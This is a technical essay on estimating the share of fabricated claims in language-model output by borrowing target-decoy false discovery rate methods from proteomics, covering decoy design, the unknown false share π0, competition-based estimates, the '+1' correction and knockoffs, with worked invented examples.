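Changing a digit at random would make poor numerical decoys for the research agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied. Most of those agents' unsupported numbers were misattributed, and a checker that only looks for a number somewhere in the files misses about nine in ten such errors. The same checker would reject nearly every randomly altered number, because those numbers wouldn't be in the files, so the decoy acceptance rate would be near zero. A better decoy would copy its number from a different run in the same files, after a check that the two runs' values differ. Very small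 changes could instead make the acceptance rate too high. If a melting point has an uncertainty of two degrees, a decoy that moves it by one degree isn't clearly false.

The last method is to ask a model for falsehoods. Liang and colleagues (*Encyclo-K*) asked DeepSeek-R1 for errors that take deep thought to find and reflect typical misconceptions in the field. Ordinary fabrications aren't written to deceive an expert. If such decoys are more convincing than the model's own false claims, they will win more than half of their contests and the estimate will be too high. Less demanding instructions might make the decoys easier to detect, but deciding how far to relax them requires some natural errors for comparison.

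Which model writes the falsehoods may matter less. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that one model, Qwen3-32B, had planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. When two other models planted the errors, the detectors' scores on the main detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that different models given the same instructions write similar falsehoods, but those falsehoods could all differ from natural errors in the same way.

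### Claims that have already won a contest

Decoys from all four recipes may also be less convincing than real fabrications for a more basic reason. A model tends to write the claims that are most plausible to it, so its fabrications have already been selected over many less plausible falsehoods. Decoys that haven't been selected this way are easier to reject, particularly when the verifier is the same model or one trained on similar text.

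The effect on the estimate can be large. In the invented example with 1,000 pairs, the claims won 940 times and the decoys 60 times, and true claims were assumed always to win. If a false claim beats its decoy 80% of the time, the 60 decoy wins are a fifth of the contests in which the claim was false. There were therefore 300 such contests, and 240 of the false claims won and stayed on the list. The true share of false claims on the list is 240/940, or 25.5%, but the estimate is still 6.4%.

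In general, if a false claim wins with probability *q*, then

false share of the final list ≈ (*D*/*T*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The same 60 decoy wins are compatible with very different lists:

| Chance that a false claim beats its decoy (*q*) | False claims kept | False share of the 940 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 60 | 6.4% |
| 60% | 90 | 9.6% |
| 80% | 240 | 25.5% |
| 90% | 540 | 57.4% |

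A small departure of *q* from one half causes a modest error, and decoys in proteomics generally keep *q* that close. For scientific claims, however, *q* could be far above one half, where the result changes quickly with *q*.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a model might accept its own errors more often than errors from elsewhere. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models not specially trained for reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Design C avoids this particular problem because the verifier sees two unlabelled statements, neither of which is part of its own reply.

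Tsui's other result, which is harder to dismiss, concerns errors that the models had made without any prompting, in mathematics and in factual answers. Even when Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Tsui points out that the models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise some of the rest. The reason hardly matters for design C, because a model that accepts around nine in ten of its own errors is a poor judge between one of them and one it didn't make. Tsui didn't run such contests, so the experiment gives no value for *q*. Newer verifiers may also do better, since the models tested are fairly old and Tsui found that training data for reasoning models contain far more examples of correction.

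The strength of the selection probably depends on the kind of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) separates errors in which the model lacks the knowledge from errors in which it has learned something wrong. In the first kind, the model gives the right and wrong answers about the same probability, so its choice is close to a guess, and a decoy that is also a guess should have a fair chance against it. In the second kind, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one, and an ordinary decoy seems unlikely to beat a claim that the right answer couldn't. The value of *q* for a whole list would then depend on the mix of the two kinds, which presumably differs between topics such as obscure bacteria and popular misconceptions in medicine.

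However, some evidence suggests that natural errors aren't much more convincing than planted ones. *HalluPeer* also tested its detectors on 1,161 real reviews in which human annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector, trained only on planted errors, found all 20. It should have missed several if natural errors were much more convincing. But with only 20 errors, a detector that misses one in ten would still find them all about 12% of the time. The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound cases, and one that flags so readily will catch many errors. Belikova and Rykov conclude more cautiously that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

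### Putting decoys through the same selection

If selection makes false claims strong, a natural fix is to select the decoys too. Proteomics does this automatically. A false target match is the best of many wrong targets for that spectrum, and it has to outscore the best of about as many decoys. Design C, as described so far, compares a selected claim with a single decoy.

The estimate can be wrong by a factor of four even if the model passed over only three other falsehoods when it chose its false claim. Suppose that the claim is the best of *n* falsehoods, that the decoy is one more falsehood from the same pool, and that the verifier ranks them as the model does. Each of the *n* + 1 falsehoods is equally likely to come first, so the decoy wins with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With *n* = 4, it wins 20% of the time, as in the case worked out above.

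If the researcher instead draws *m* falsehoods from the pool and enters the best of them, the decoy wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), which returns to one half when *m* equals *n*. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with small decoy databases, where false matches fell on targets and decoys in proportion to the number of distinct peptides on each side.

A researcher could ask the model for a dozen false answers to the same question and keep the one it rates most likely. The rewriting method from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* offers a weaker safeguard. It checks that a falsehood could be the model's own output, but a decoy can pass that check without being the model's best candidate, as a real fabrication had to be.

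*n* is unknown because nobody can count the falsehoods a model could have produced instead, whereas a laboratory can count the peptides in its databases. If each decoy is chosen from too few candidates, the decoys will be less convincing than the claims, and if it is chosen from too many, they will be more convincing. The search for a convincing alternative to a false claim may also turn up the truth. If the claim gives the wrong year for a discovery, the alternative the model rates most likely could easily be the right year, and a good verifier will choose it. This raises the estimate of fabrication, which is safer than lowering it.

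When a model knows something about the subject, a false claim has to beat the true answer as well as the other false ones. In a spectrum search, a decoy also has to beat the correct peptide if the database contains it. In design C, the true answer isn't in the comparison when the claim is false, so a decoy can enter without having beaten it. A researcher would need to know the true answers to impose this condition on the decoys, and decoys would then be unnecessary.

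No recipe for decoys guarantees that they will be accepted as often as real fabrications, so it is better to measure whether they are, as laboratories do with shifted masses. This requires false claims that the model wrote itself, which can be collected by asking it about invented subjects, where no right answer exists. If a model reports that the invented "Temporibacter coli" grows best at 37°C, the claim is false and is also the answer the model itself chose. Another option is to withhold the evidence. Belikova and Rykov describe a test set called PsiloQA that removes the passage needed to answer each question, which leads models to give unsupported answers. Some of those answers would be right by luck and would have to be removed.

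The test could run as follows.

1. Ask the model about invented subjects and keep the replies that state a specific finding.
2. Write a decoy for each one, with the recipe planned for the real claims.
3. Let the verifier choose between the two, under the same instructions as in the real run.
4. Divide the number of decoy wins by the number of claim wins.
5. Divide *D*/*T* from the real run by this ratio.

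In a made-up example, a researcher tests 200 claims about invented subjects. If the decoys win 100 contests, the recipe is fair and needs no correction. If they win 40 and the claims win 160, the ratio is 0.25, and the 6.4% from the real run is corrected to 25.5%. The researcher doesn't have to know *n* or why the decoys are weak. The test would also detect a verifier that distinguishes decoys from claims by their style, provided both sets of decoys have the same style.

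The ratio is less certain to hold for claims about real subjects. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented, rare and common subjects, in 64 combinations of model, question and type of subject. The rates for invented subjects correlated at 0.78 with those for rare subjects, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. This suggests that the correction would work best for claims about obscure subjects, although declining to answer isn't the same as choosing between two falsehoods.

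The test would suit well-known subjects less, because it covers only one of the two kinds of error in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. A model can't have learned anything wrong about a bacterium that doesn't exist, so its claims about one are essentially guesses, and a decoy has a fair chance against a guess. The test leaves out learned errors, against which decoys do worst, so it would probably make the decoys look stronger than they are, and the corrected estimate would still be too low wherever learned errors are common. Measuring *q* for those errors requires real false claims that people have identified by hand. A few hundred would be enough for a rough value, but they would have to come from the same model and field as the list under study.

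Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for scientific claims. Without one, a researcher who counts 60 decoy wins cannot tell whether 6% or 25% of the claims on the list are false.

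## Why the share of false claims must be known

In design B, where a verifier judges claims one at a time, even perfectly realistic decoys aren't enough to estimate the false discovery rate without π0, the share of false claims among all those the verifier judges.

### A mixture of two groups

The usual calculation treats the list as a mixture of true and false claims, and assumes that the verifier accepts each group at its own rate. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (Xiang, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general version, called the two-groups model. A share π0 of the items is false, and their scores follow one distribution. The scores of the true items follow another, and a researcher sees only the mixture. If decoys resemble the false items, their scores show the distribution for the false group, but they show nothing about the true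 group.

Let *A* be the share of all claims that the verifier accepts, and *a* the share of decoys that it accepts. If it accepts false claims at the same rate as decoys, then claims that are both false and accepted make up π0 × *a* of the list. Dividing by the accepted share gives

false share of accepted claims = π0 × *a* / *A*

*A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* (Granholm, Noble and Käll, 2012) describes the same calculation for laboratories that search target and decoy databases separately. The calculation divides the number of decoy matches above the threshold by the number of target matches above it, then multiplies the result by the expected share of all target matches that are incorrect.

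In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The verifier accepts 90% of the true claims (720) and 10% of the false ones (20), or 740 in all. The overall acceptance rate, *A*, is therefore 74%, and the acceptance rate for false claims, *a*, is 10%. The false share of the accepted claims is 0.2 × 0.1/0.74, or 2.7%.

The researcher can measure *A* and *a*, but doesn't know that 200 claims were false. The simplest option is to set π0 to 1, which assumes every claim was false. This gives an estimate of 13.5%, five times the real figure. No other value of π0 gives a higher estimate, so this is cautious, but it would make a fairly good list look bad.

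The two measured rates can't settle the matter, because different lists would produce the same ones:

| False claims among the 1,000 | True claims that the verifier accepts | False share of the 740 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0% |
| 200 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 289 | 100% | 3.9% |

A strict verifier checking a flawless list and a lenient one checking a poor list would both accept 740 claims. Xiang and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, many different pairs of groups and many values of π0 fit the observed scores.

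### An upper limit from the rejected claims

The last row of the table is the worst case, and a researcher can calculate it from *A* and *a* alone. The verifier rejects a share 1 − *A* of all claims. It also rejects a share 1 − *a* of the false ones, which make up π0(1 − *a*) of the list. The rejected false claims can't outnumber the rejected claims, so

π0 ≤ (1 − *A*)/(1 − *a*)

In the example this is 0.26/0.9, or 28.9%, so at most 3.9% of the accepted claims are false. The limit would be exact if the verifier accepted every true claim, but here it is too high because 80 of the 260 rejected claims were true.

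*Assigning Significance to Peptides Identified by Tandem Mass Spectrometry Using Decoy Databases*, by Käll, Storey and colleagues, applies this reasoning to 34,499 yeast spectra. Above the threshold there were 3,849 target matches and 219 decoy matches, which gives an FDR of 5.7% if π0 is set to 1. Below it there were 30,650 target matches and 34,280 decoy matches. The ratio of these two counts, 89%, is the upper limit on π0.

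They then looked further down the scores, where few correct matches fall, and combined the ratios from many cut-offs. This lowered the estimate of π0 to 86% and the estimated FDR to 4.9%. The correction was modest because most of their matches were false. It would be much larger for a model that is right most of the time, as with the drop from 13.5% to 3.9%.

A verifier that gives scores instead of verdicts allows the same refinement. Suppose half of the decoys score below some very low mark, and so do 104 of the 1,000 claims (100 false and 4 true). The limit on π0 is then 0.104/0.5, or 20.8%, and the estimate falls to 2.8%. Lowering the mark further doesn't always improve the estimate. Käll and colleagues found a surplus of target matches at the lowest scores, probably from poor spectra, and badly worded claims could have the same effect.

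Current verifiers reject many true claims, which raises the limit. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three LLMs on about 2,000 scientific claims, 858 of which were supported by the evidence. Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of these. The limit on the unsupported share, calculated from Qwen3's counts, is 72% or more, although the real share was about 58%. Two annotators checked automatic labels for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Among claims on which they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of one verifier's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

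The number of rejections also depends heavily on the verifier. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of a search tool that answers questions from Reddit comments, ran two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, and the audit concluded that these measurements alone could not identify the true rate. With decoys, a researcher could calculate an upper limit on the true rate from each verifier's rejections and its decoy acceptance rate. If both limits were valid, the researcher could use the lower one.

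Another option is to measure the verifier's acceptance rate, *t*, on statements known to be true. Then π0 = (*t* − *A*)/(*t* − *a*), which in the example is 0.16/0.8, or 20%. But those statements would have to resemble the model's true claims as closely as decoys have to resemble its false ones, and the verifier may accept textbook sentences more often than new findings. Checking a random sample of the model's claims by hand estimates π0 more directly.

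### Why competition does not need π0

In *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?*, Etourneau and Burger (2022) distinguish two uses of decoys. Separate searches use them to describe the false matches as a group, while a competition uses them to challenge individual targets. Design B uses decoys to describe false claims, and design C uses them as challengers.

Suppose the researcher in the example writes one decoy for each of the 1,000 claims, 200 of which are false. When decoys and claims are scored separately, 100 decoys pass but only 20 false claims do, so the decoy count has to be scaled down by π0, the share of claims that are false. When each decoy competes with its claim instead, 800 decoys face true claims and nearly all of them lose. Those that lose drop out of the count without anyone having to know which ones they were.

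If we keep only winners that the verifier accepts, we can calculate the size of the effect by assuming that the verifier judges the two members of a pair independently and that a true claim it accepts always beats its decoy.

- In the 200 pairs with a false claim, at least one member passes in 19% of cases, or 38 pairs. A fair contest splits these into 19 false claims and 19 decoys.
- In the 800 pairs with a true claim, 720 true claims pass. In 8 pairs the verifier rejects the true claim and accepts its decoy.

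There are 739 winning claims and 27 winning decoys, so the estimate is 27/739, or 3.7%. The real figure is 19/739, or 2.6%. The estimate is slightly high because the verifier rejects some true claims, which is also why the upper limit of 3.9% is high. But the researcher did not need a value for π0 to calculate the estimate.

In *Improved False Discovery Rate Estimation Procedure for Shotgun Proteomics*, Keich, Kertesz-Farkas and Noble compared the two approaches mathematically and with simulated scores. The competition estimate *D*/*T* approached the right value as the number of spectra grew. It requires only that the equal-chance assumption holds for each spectrum.

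Separate searches require the scores of false matches to follow the same distribution for every spectrum, but raw scores often don't. For example, Granholm and colleagues note that peptides with a single electric charge score lower in Sequest than peptides with several. A verifier could similarly give higher scores to any claim about a familiar subject, whether true or false. A contest between two claims about the same subject largely removes this bias, which remains when a single threshold is used for the whole list.

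Keich and colleagues also found that both common versions of the separate search were biased. The estimate was too high with π0 set to 1, as expected, and too low with the correction by Käll and colleagues. That correction estimates the share of foreign spectra, whose peptide isn't in the database, but doesn't count the wrong matches for native spectra, whose peptide is in it. In simulations where half of the spectra were foreign, the corrected estimate of the share of false matches was 49.6%, while the true share was 51.9%.

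The missing errors are few, but they score unusually well because each has outscored a correct match. With the distributions that Keich and colleagues simulated, these errors score about 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for false matches in general. The equivalent in model output is a false claim that the model produced instead of a right answer it had also learned. Such claims could pass a verifier more often than ordinary decoys do.

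Keich and colleagues designed the mix-max method to include these errors. For each decoy above the threshold, with score *z*, it adds up two parts:

estimated false matches = sum of [π0 + (1 − π0) × P(correct match scores below *z*)]

The first part covers foreign spectra, for which any match is false. The second covers native spectra, where a wrong match with score *z* ranks first only if the correct match scores lower. The estimated FDR is the sum of the two parts divided by the number of accepted targets. In the simulations, this method removed most of the bias.

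Mix-max still needs an estimate of π0 and scores that mean the same thing for every spectrum. It also assumes that the search engine chose the top peptide for each spectrum using the same score as the calculation. A model doesn't normally choose its claims by the verifier's score, so the method probably only suits systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest verifier score.

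A variant of the decoy method may suit language models better. In *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries*, Madej and Lam (2025) replaced the decoys with spectra from a different organism, whose peptides are mostly missing from the database. The false matches then come from the ordinary search, not from artificial sequences. For a language model, the equivalent would be its own claims about invented subjects. In simulations, the estimates were close to the truth when there were about as many added spectra as real ones. With half as many, the estimates were too high, mainly at rates above 3%, and slightly too low at rates below 1%. Madej and Lam also warn that the results can depend on how closely the two organisms are related, which suggests that invented subjects should resemble the real ones.

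Proteomics researchers disagree about which approach is better. Etourneau and Burger prefer to use decoys to describe false matches, because the results of competition vary with how the decoys were randomly generated. Keich and colleagues recommend competition when scores aren't comparable between spectra. Their advice seems more relevant to scientific claims, because verifiers' scores are unlikely to be comparable between subjects and π0 is usually unknown.

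### When real fabrications pass more easily than decoys

These calculations all assume that the verifier accepts false claims and decoys at the same rate. The table shows how the 1,000-claim example changes if the verifier accepts more than 10% of false claims but still accepts 10% of decoys.

| Real false claims that pass | Claims accepted | Actual false share | Estimate with π0 = 1 | Estimate with the upper limit on π0 |
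|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 740 | 2.7% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 760 | 5.3% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 840 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 2.1% |

Both estimates fall as the list gets worse. At 40%, one accepted claim in ten is false, but the supposed upper limit is 2.8%. The verifier has accepted 60 more false claims, so it has rejected 200 claims instead of 260, and the formula estimates fewer false claims when there are fewer rejections.

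Setting π0 to 1 gives a wide safety margin, but the estimate can still be too low. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, this happens once the verifier accepts more than half of the false ones. Competition also fails. If the verifier accepts 40% of the false claims, competition gives an estimate of 3.0% when the real figure is 9.5%, under the same assumptions as before and with an even split when both members of a pair pass.

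The remedy is to replace the decoy acceptance rate with the rate at which the verifier accepts the model's own false claims. If tests on invented subjects showed that this rate was 40%, the limit on π0 would become 0.2/0.6, or 33.3%, and the estimate would become 16.7%. The estimate is well above the actual 10%, but it is a valid upper limit again.

### Claims that fit neither group

Many claims aren't clearly true or false. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) had annotators label 1,913 claims from eleven LLMs' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, often about health. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1%, and did neither for 29.2%. The remaining 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. Only two claims had no candidate page, so a lack of search results doesn't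 explain why the evidence so often settled nothing.

π0 therefore depends on what a researcher does with the unresolved claims. If they are left out, 21% of the claims are false. If they count as false, the figure is 47%. The definitions differ between studies, too. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) treats a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it, where Niwa and colleagues would say that there is not enough information. It reserves "uncertain" for cases such as partial support with caveats, or disagreement between equally credible sources.

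A researcher can choose one definition and state it. It is harder to deal with verifiers that accept the different kinds of claim at different rates, as *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* found:

| Verifier | Accepted claims that the evidence contradicts (of 152) | Accepted claims without enough evidence (of about 1,030) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57 (38%) | 179 (17%) |
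| Llama 3.1 | 32 (21%) | 65 (6%) |
| Qwen3 | 2 (1%) | 35 (3%) |

A decoy with an altered detail usually contradicts the evidence, but a fabricated claim may have no evidence for or against it. If the models accepted decoys as often as they accepted contradicted claims, the decoys would make Mistral look about twice as lenient towards unsupported claims as it is. They would also make Qwen3 look stricter than it is, though two acceptances are too few to say by how much.

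Misattributed claims can distort the estimate more. Suppose that 160 of the 200 false claims in the example are misattributed numbers, about the same share that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found among unsupported numbers, and that the other 40 are invented. The verifier only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files. It accepts all 800 true claims, 90% of the misattributed ones and 5% of the invented ones. Of these 946 accepted claims, 146 are false, or 15.4%. If the decoys are random numbers, which also pass 5% of the time, using the upper limit on π0 gives an estimate of 0.3%, and even setting π0 to 1 gives only 5.3%.

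A better verifier reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave an LLM the same evidence as their strict checking program, the LLM accepted about three times as many misattributed claims. Separate decoys for misattributed and invented claims would show the acceptance rate for each type, but the researcher would then need to know the share of each type instead of the single share π0.

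Half-true claims raise the same difficulty. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, with web search switched off. 85 of the references (28.3%) did not exist, and another 80 had errors such as a wrong author, year or page number. π0 is 28% if only the invented references count as false, and 55% if those with errors do too. An invented decoy reference would not resemble a real one with the wrong year closely enough to represent it well. It is best to remove unsettled claims here as well, because the upper limit counts as false any that the verifier rejects.

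### Well-studied and obscure subjects

A single π0 for a whole list can also hide large differences between subjects. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) checked all 176 references in GPT-4o's literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 19.9% were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, which is widely studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. In a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating, 11 of the 24 references were fabricated.

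The newer models that Seifi and Seyfi tested varied as much. The fabricated share ranged from 6.7% to 50% between topics, with 30 references per topic. The topics with the most fabrication also differed between models. On raised pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten references and Grok-4 none, but on monitoring the injured brain Grok-4 fabricated nine. Ten references for each model and topic are too few to give precise rates, but the differences suggest that a researcher can't use another model's π0.

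There is a theoretical reason to expect more false claims about obscure subjects. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on a result by Kalai and Vempala about calibrated models, whose probabilities for statements match how often such statements occur. The rate at which these models produce false statements should be at least the share of their training data made up of facts that appear only once. Obscure subjects presumably have more of these facts. The result can't be used to estimate π0 for a particular subject, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and concerns text generated without a question.

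Suppose that half of the 1,000 claims concern well-studied subjects and half concern obscure ones:

| Subjects | Claims | False | Accepted | False and accepted | False share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 500 | 30 | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Obscure | 500 | 170 | 314 | 17 | 5.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |

The verifier is equally good on both halves, but an accepted claim about an obscure subject is nearly eight times as likely to be false. The difference would be larger if the verifier were worse at judging obscure subjects, which seems likely. The overall rate of 2.7% would badly mislead someone who reads only the obscure half.

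Proteomics has the same problem with proteins that a laboratory identifies from a single peptide. Sennels, Bukowski-Wills and Rappsilber (2009), in *Improved results in proteomics*, searched spectra from the bacterium *E. coli* against a target database that also contained plant and chicken sequences. These made up 95% of the database, so nearly all false matches would be to plant or chicken sequences and could be recognised. In one list, 42 of the 510 proteins with a single matching peptide were false (8%), but none of the 872 proteins with two or more were. When Sennels and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, the false share of single-peptide proteins fell to 2% (3 of 127). The stricter threshold for single-peptide proteins removed most of them, but the looser threshold for the other class raised the number of *E. coli* peptides identified in that class from 5,156 to 7,670.

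A researcher could divide a model's claims into classes by subject, or by whether other results support them. The researcher must be able to assign each claim to a class without knowing whether it is true, and should choose the classes before seeing which decoys pass.

Error rates also vary with the score. When Sennels and colleagues set the FDR of the whole list to about 5%, about 40% of the peptides right at the threshold were false. Statisticians call the error rate at a given score the local false discovery rate. The FDR of a list is the average of its items' local rates, so very reliable items can offset unreliable ones. When Xiang and colleagues divided the accepted HIV drug-resistance mutations into thirds by score, the share of false ones rose from the strongest third to the weakest.

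Their method for estimating local rates would suit design C, because it doesn't require π0. It uses the margin by which each winner beats its opponent. A false claim should be as likely to win by a given margin as to lose by it, so the number of decoys that win by about that margin estimates the number of false claims that win by that much. If some decoys beat true claims, the estimate tends to be too high.

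In the invented contest with 940 winning claims and 60 winning decoys, suppose that 100 of the claims and 50 of the decoys won narrowly. The estimated false share is 50% for the narrow winners and 1.2% (10/840) for the rest, compared with 6.4% for the whole list. A researcher could drop the 100 narrow winners or check them by hand. However, the 1.2% estimate depends on only ten decoys.

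## How many decoys are needed and what they guarantee

The estimate of 1.2% for the clear winners depended on ten decoys. Even if every false claim is as likely to beat its decoy as to lose to it, ten winning decoys don't mean exactly ten false claims, just as ten tails in a series of coin tosses don't mean exactly ten heads.

Ebadi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR*, work out how far the number of false targets can be from the number of decoys. If a researcher reads down the ranked list and stops at the *d*-th decoy, the number of false targets above it averages *d*, with a variance of 2*d*. The typical error is the square root of the variance, about 4.5 claims for ten decoys and 11 for 60. As a share of the decoy count, the error is 45% at ten decoys, 18% at 60 and still 10% at 200.

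These are winning decoys, and a good verifier produces few of them. In the invented contest, 1,000 pairs produced 60 decoy wins, so 200 wins would take over 3,000 pairs.

The same distribution gives an upper limit that the number of false claims will exceed at most 5% of the time:

| Winning decoys | Estimated false claims | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
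| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 235 |

The list of 940 claims could therefore contain 80 false ones (8.5%, compared with an estimate of 6.4%), and the 840 clear winners could contain 19 (2.3%, compared with 1.2%). Even a list on which no decoy won could contain four false claims, which would be 20% of a list with 20 entries.

These limits apply only if the researcher chose the score threshold before seeing the results. Anyone who tries several thresholds needs a limit that holds for all of them at once. An earlier formula by Katsevich and Ramdas gives such a limit by adding one to the number of decoys and multiplying the result by about 4.5. With 60 decoys, the limit is 274 false claims, or 29% of the list. Ebadi and colleagues calculate tighter limits by simulation. Across 108 combinations of simulated data and settings, the median limit on the false share was 7.9% with their better method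 at 95% confidence, and 18.9% with an improved version of the older formula.

### The "+1"

At a fixed threshold, *D*/*T* overestimates the fabricated share on average. But laboratories usually choose the most lenient threshold that keeps *D*/*T* within their limit, which favours thresholds that few decoys happen to pass.

He and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose every match is false, perhaps because someone searched the wrong database. Half the time, the top match is a target. With only that match counted, *D*/*T* is 0/1, which meets any limit, so the laboratory reports at least one match and everything it reports is false. The average FDP is therefore at least 50%, even if the limit is 1%.

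The remedy is to add one to the decoy count and require (*D* + 1)/*T* to stay within the limit. A list of one target and no decoys then has an estimated FDR of 100%. At a limit of 5%, a list without decoys needs at least 20 targets to pass, and the chance that 20 false matches would all be targets is about one in a million.

He and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the FDR within the limit α. The proof assumes that each false match is an independent, fair coin toss.

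1. Count the false targets that score above the first decoy. This is the number of heads before the first tail, which averages slightly less than one.
2. Take the chosen threshold, with *F* false targets and *D* decoys above it. Unless the whole list passed, the next match below it must be a decoy, since another target would have lowered the estimate and moved the threshold down. The false targets therefore fall into *D* + 1 gaps, each ending at a decoy. All the gaps hold *F*/(*D* + 1) false targets on average. The first gap averages less than one, so *F*/(*D* + 1) does too. (If the whole list passed, the last gap has no decoy at its end, but the averages are the same.)
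3. The rule accepts a list only if *T* is at least (*D* + 1)/α. The false share, *F*/*T*, is then at most α × *F*/(*D* + 1), which averages less than α.

Adding one to the decoy count in effect counts the decoy just below the threshold. This makes little difference to a long list. In the invented contest, the estimate rises from 60/940 to 61/940, or from 6.4% to 6.5%. He and colleagues tested the rules with and without the added one on real spectra, using a 5% limit. But without it, the FDR reached 50% when there were few correct identifications.

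Adding less than 1 to the decoy count wouldn't help, at least at the usual FDR limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, show that at a limit of 5%, adding any number above 0.95 and below 1 produces the same list as adding 1, because the counts are whole numbers. Adding 0.95 lets a list with no decoys pass with 19 targets instead of 20, and they constructed a case in which the FDR then exceeds 5%. In simulations of that case, about 300 matches were enough for the FDR to exceed the limit.

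### One list and the average list

The proof applies to the average false discovery proportion (FDP) over many experiments. *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* applied the rule 900 times to data from a known mixture of 18 proteins, with a limit of 5%. The average FDP was 4.7%, within the limit, but in some runs the FDP was well above 5%.

The same study offers a stricter procedure for researchers who want a guarantee about their own list. It goes down the ranking and stops as soon as there are too many decoys to be confident that the FDP is within the limit. For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, no decoy may appear among the top 80 winners. If more than 5% of those 80 were false, at least five false claims would all have had to beat their decoys, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. The procedure allows the first decoy to appear only at 121st place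 or later.

In the 900 runs, the stricter procedure exceeded the limit 36 times (4%), and it typically found 6.7% fewer correct peptides. It also needs longer lists:

| Limit on the false share | Shortest list that can pass on average (FDR) | Shortest list that can pass with 95% confidence (FDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 |

A list this short passes only if no decoy appears on it. For data sets with fewer than about 100 identifications, He and colleagues recommend a limit of 5% or 10% instead of 1%. The same advice would suit a single model-written literature review, which may contain only a few dozen claims.

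### Knockoffs and p-values

Statisticians use the same count to choose variables in a regression, for example to find out which mutations make HIV resistant to a drug. Barber and Candès introduced the method in 2015. For each variable, they construct an artificial one, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with all the other variables as the original. To compare each variable with its knockoff, statisticians commonly fit a regression that includes both sets of variables, then subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the original's (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). If the original variable has no effect, the result is equally likely to be positive or negative.

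Large positive scores then count as target wins and large negative scores as decoy wins, and the proof requires the same "+1". Hemerik explains that without it, the method controls only a modified rate, which adds 1/α to the length of the list. At a limit of 5%, the number of false claims on a list of five is divided by 25 rather than 5, which makes a short list look more accurate than it is.

Under certain conditions, there is a proof that an irrelevant variable and its knockoff are equally likely to score higher. One version of the method requires the joint distribution of all the variables, which Hemerik calls a big assumption. There is no such proof for false sentences written by a language model, so adding one to the decoy count guarantees nothing about scientific claims unless a researcher has tested the decoys.

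It also isn't enough for a decoy to have an even chance of beating a false claim. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (Freestone, Tarr and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exact copy of each variable would meet the correlation requirement but would be useless, because a variable that matters would do no better than its own copy. Similarly, a decoy that merely paraphrases its claim would win half the time against true claims as well as false ones, and the estimated FDR would be about 100%.

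Researchers could instead write several decoys for each claim and calculate a p-value, the probability that a false claim would score so well by chance. Lee, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Compound p-values for competition-based testing*, give the formula for a claim with *n* decoys:

*p* = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (*n* + 1)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to turn p-values into a list of accepted claims. It sorts *m* claims by p-value and accepts the first *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th p-value is no more than α × *k*/*m*. With α set to 5%, accepting 500 of 1,000 claims requires p-values of 2.5% or less, which takes at least 39 decoys per claim. Accepting only one would take at least 19,999 decoys for that claim.

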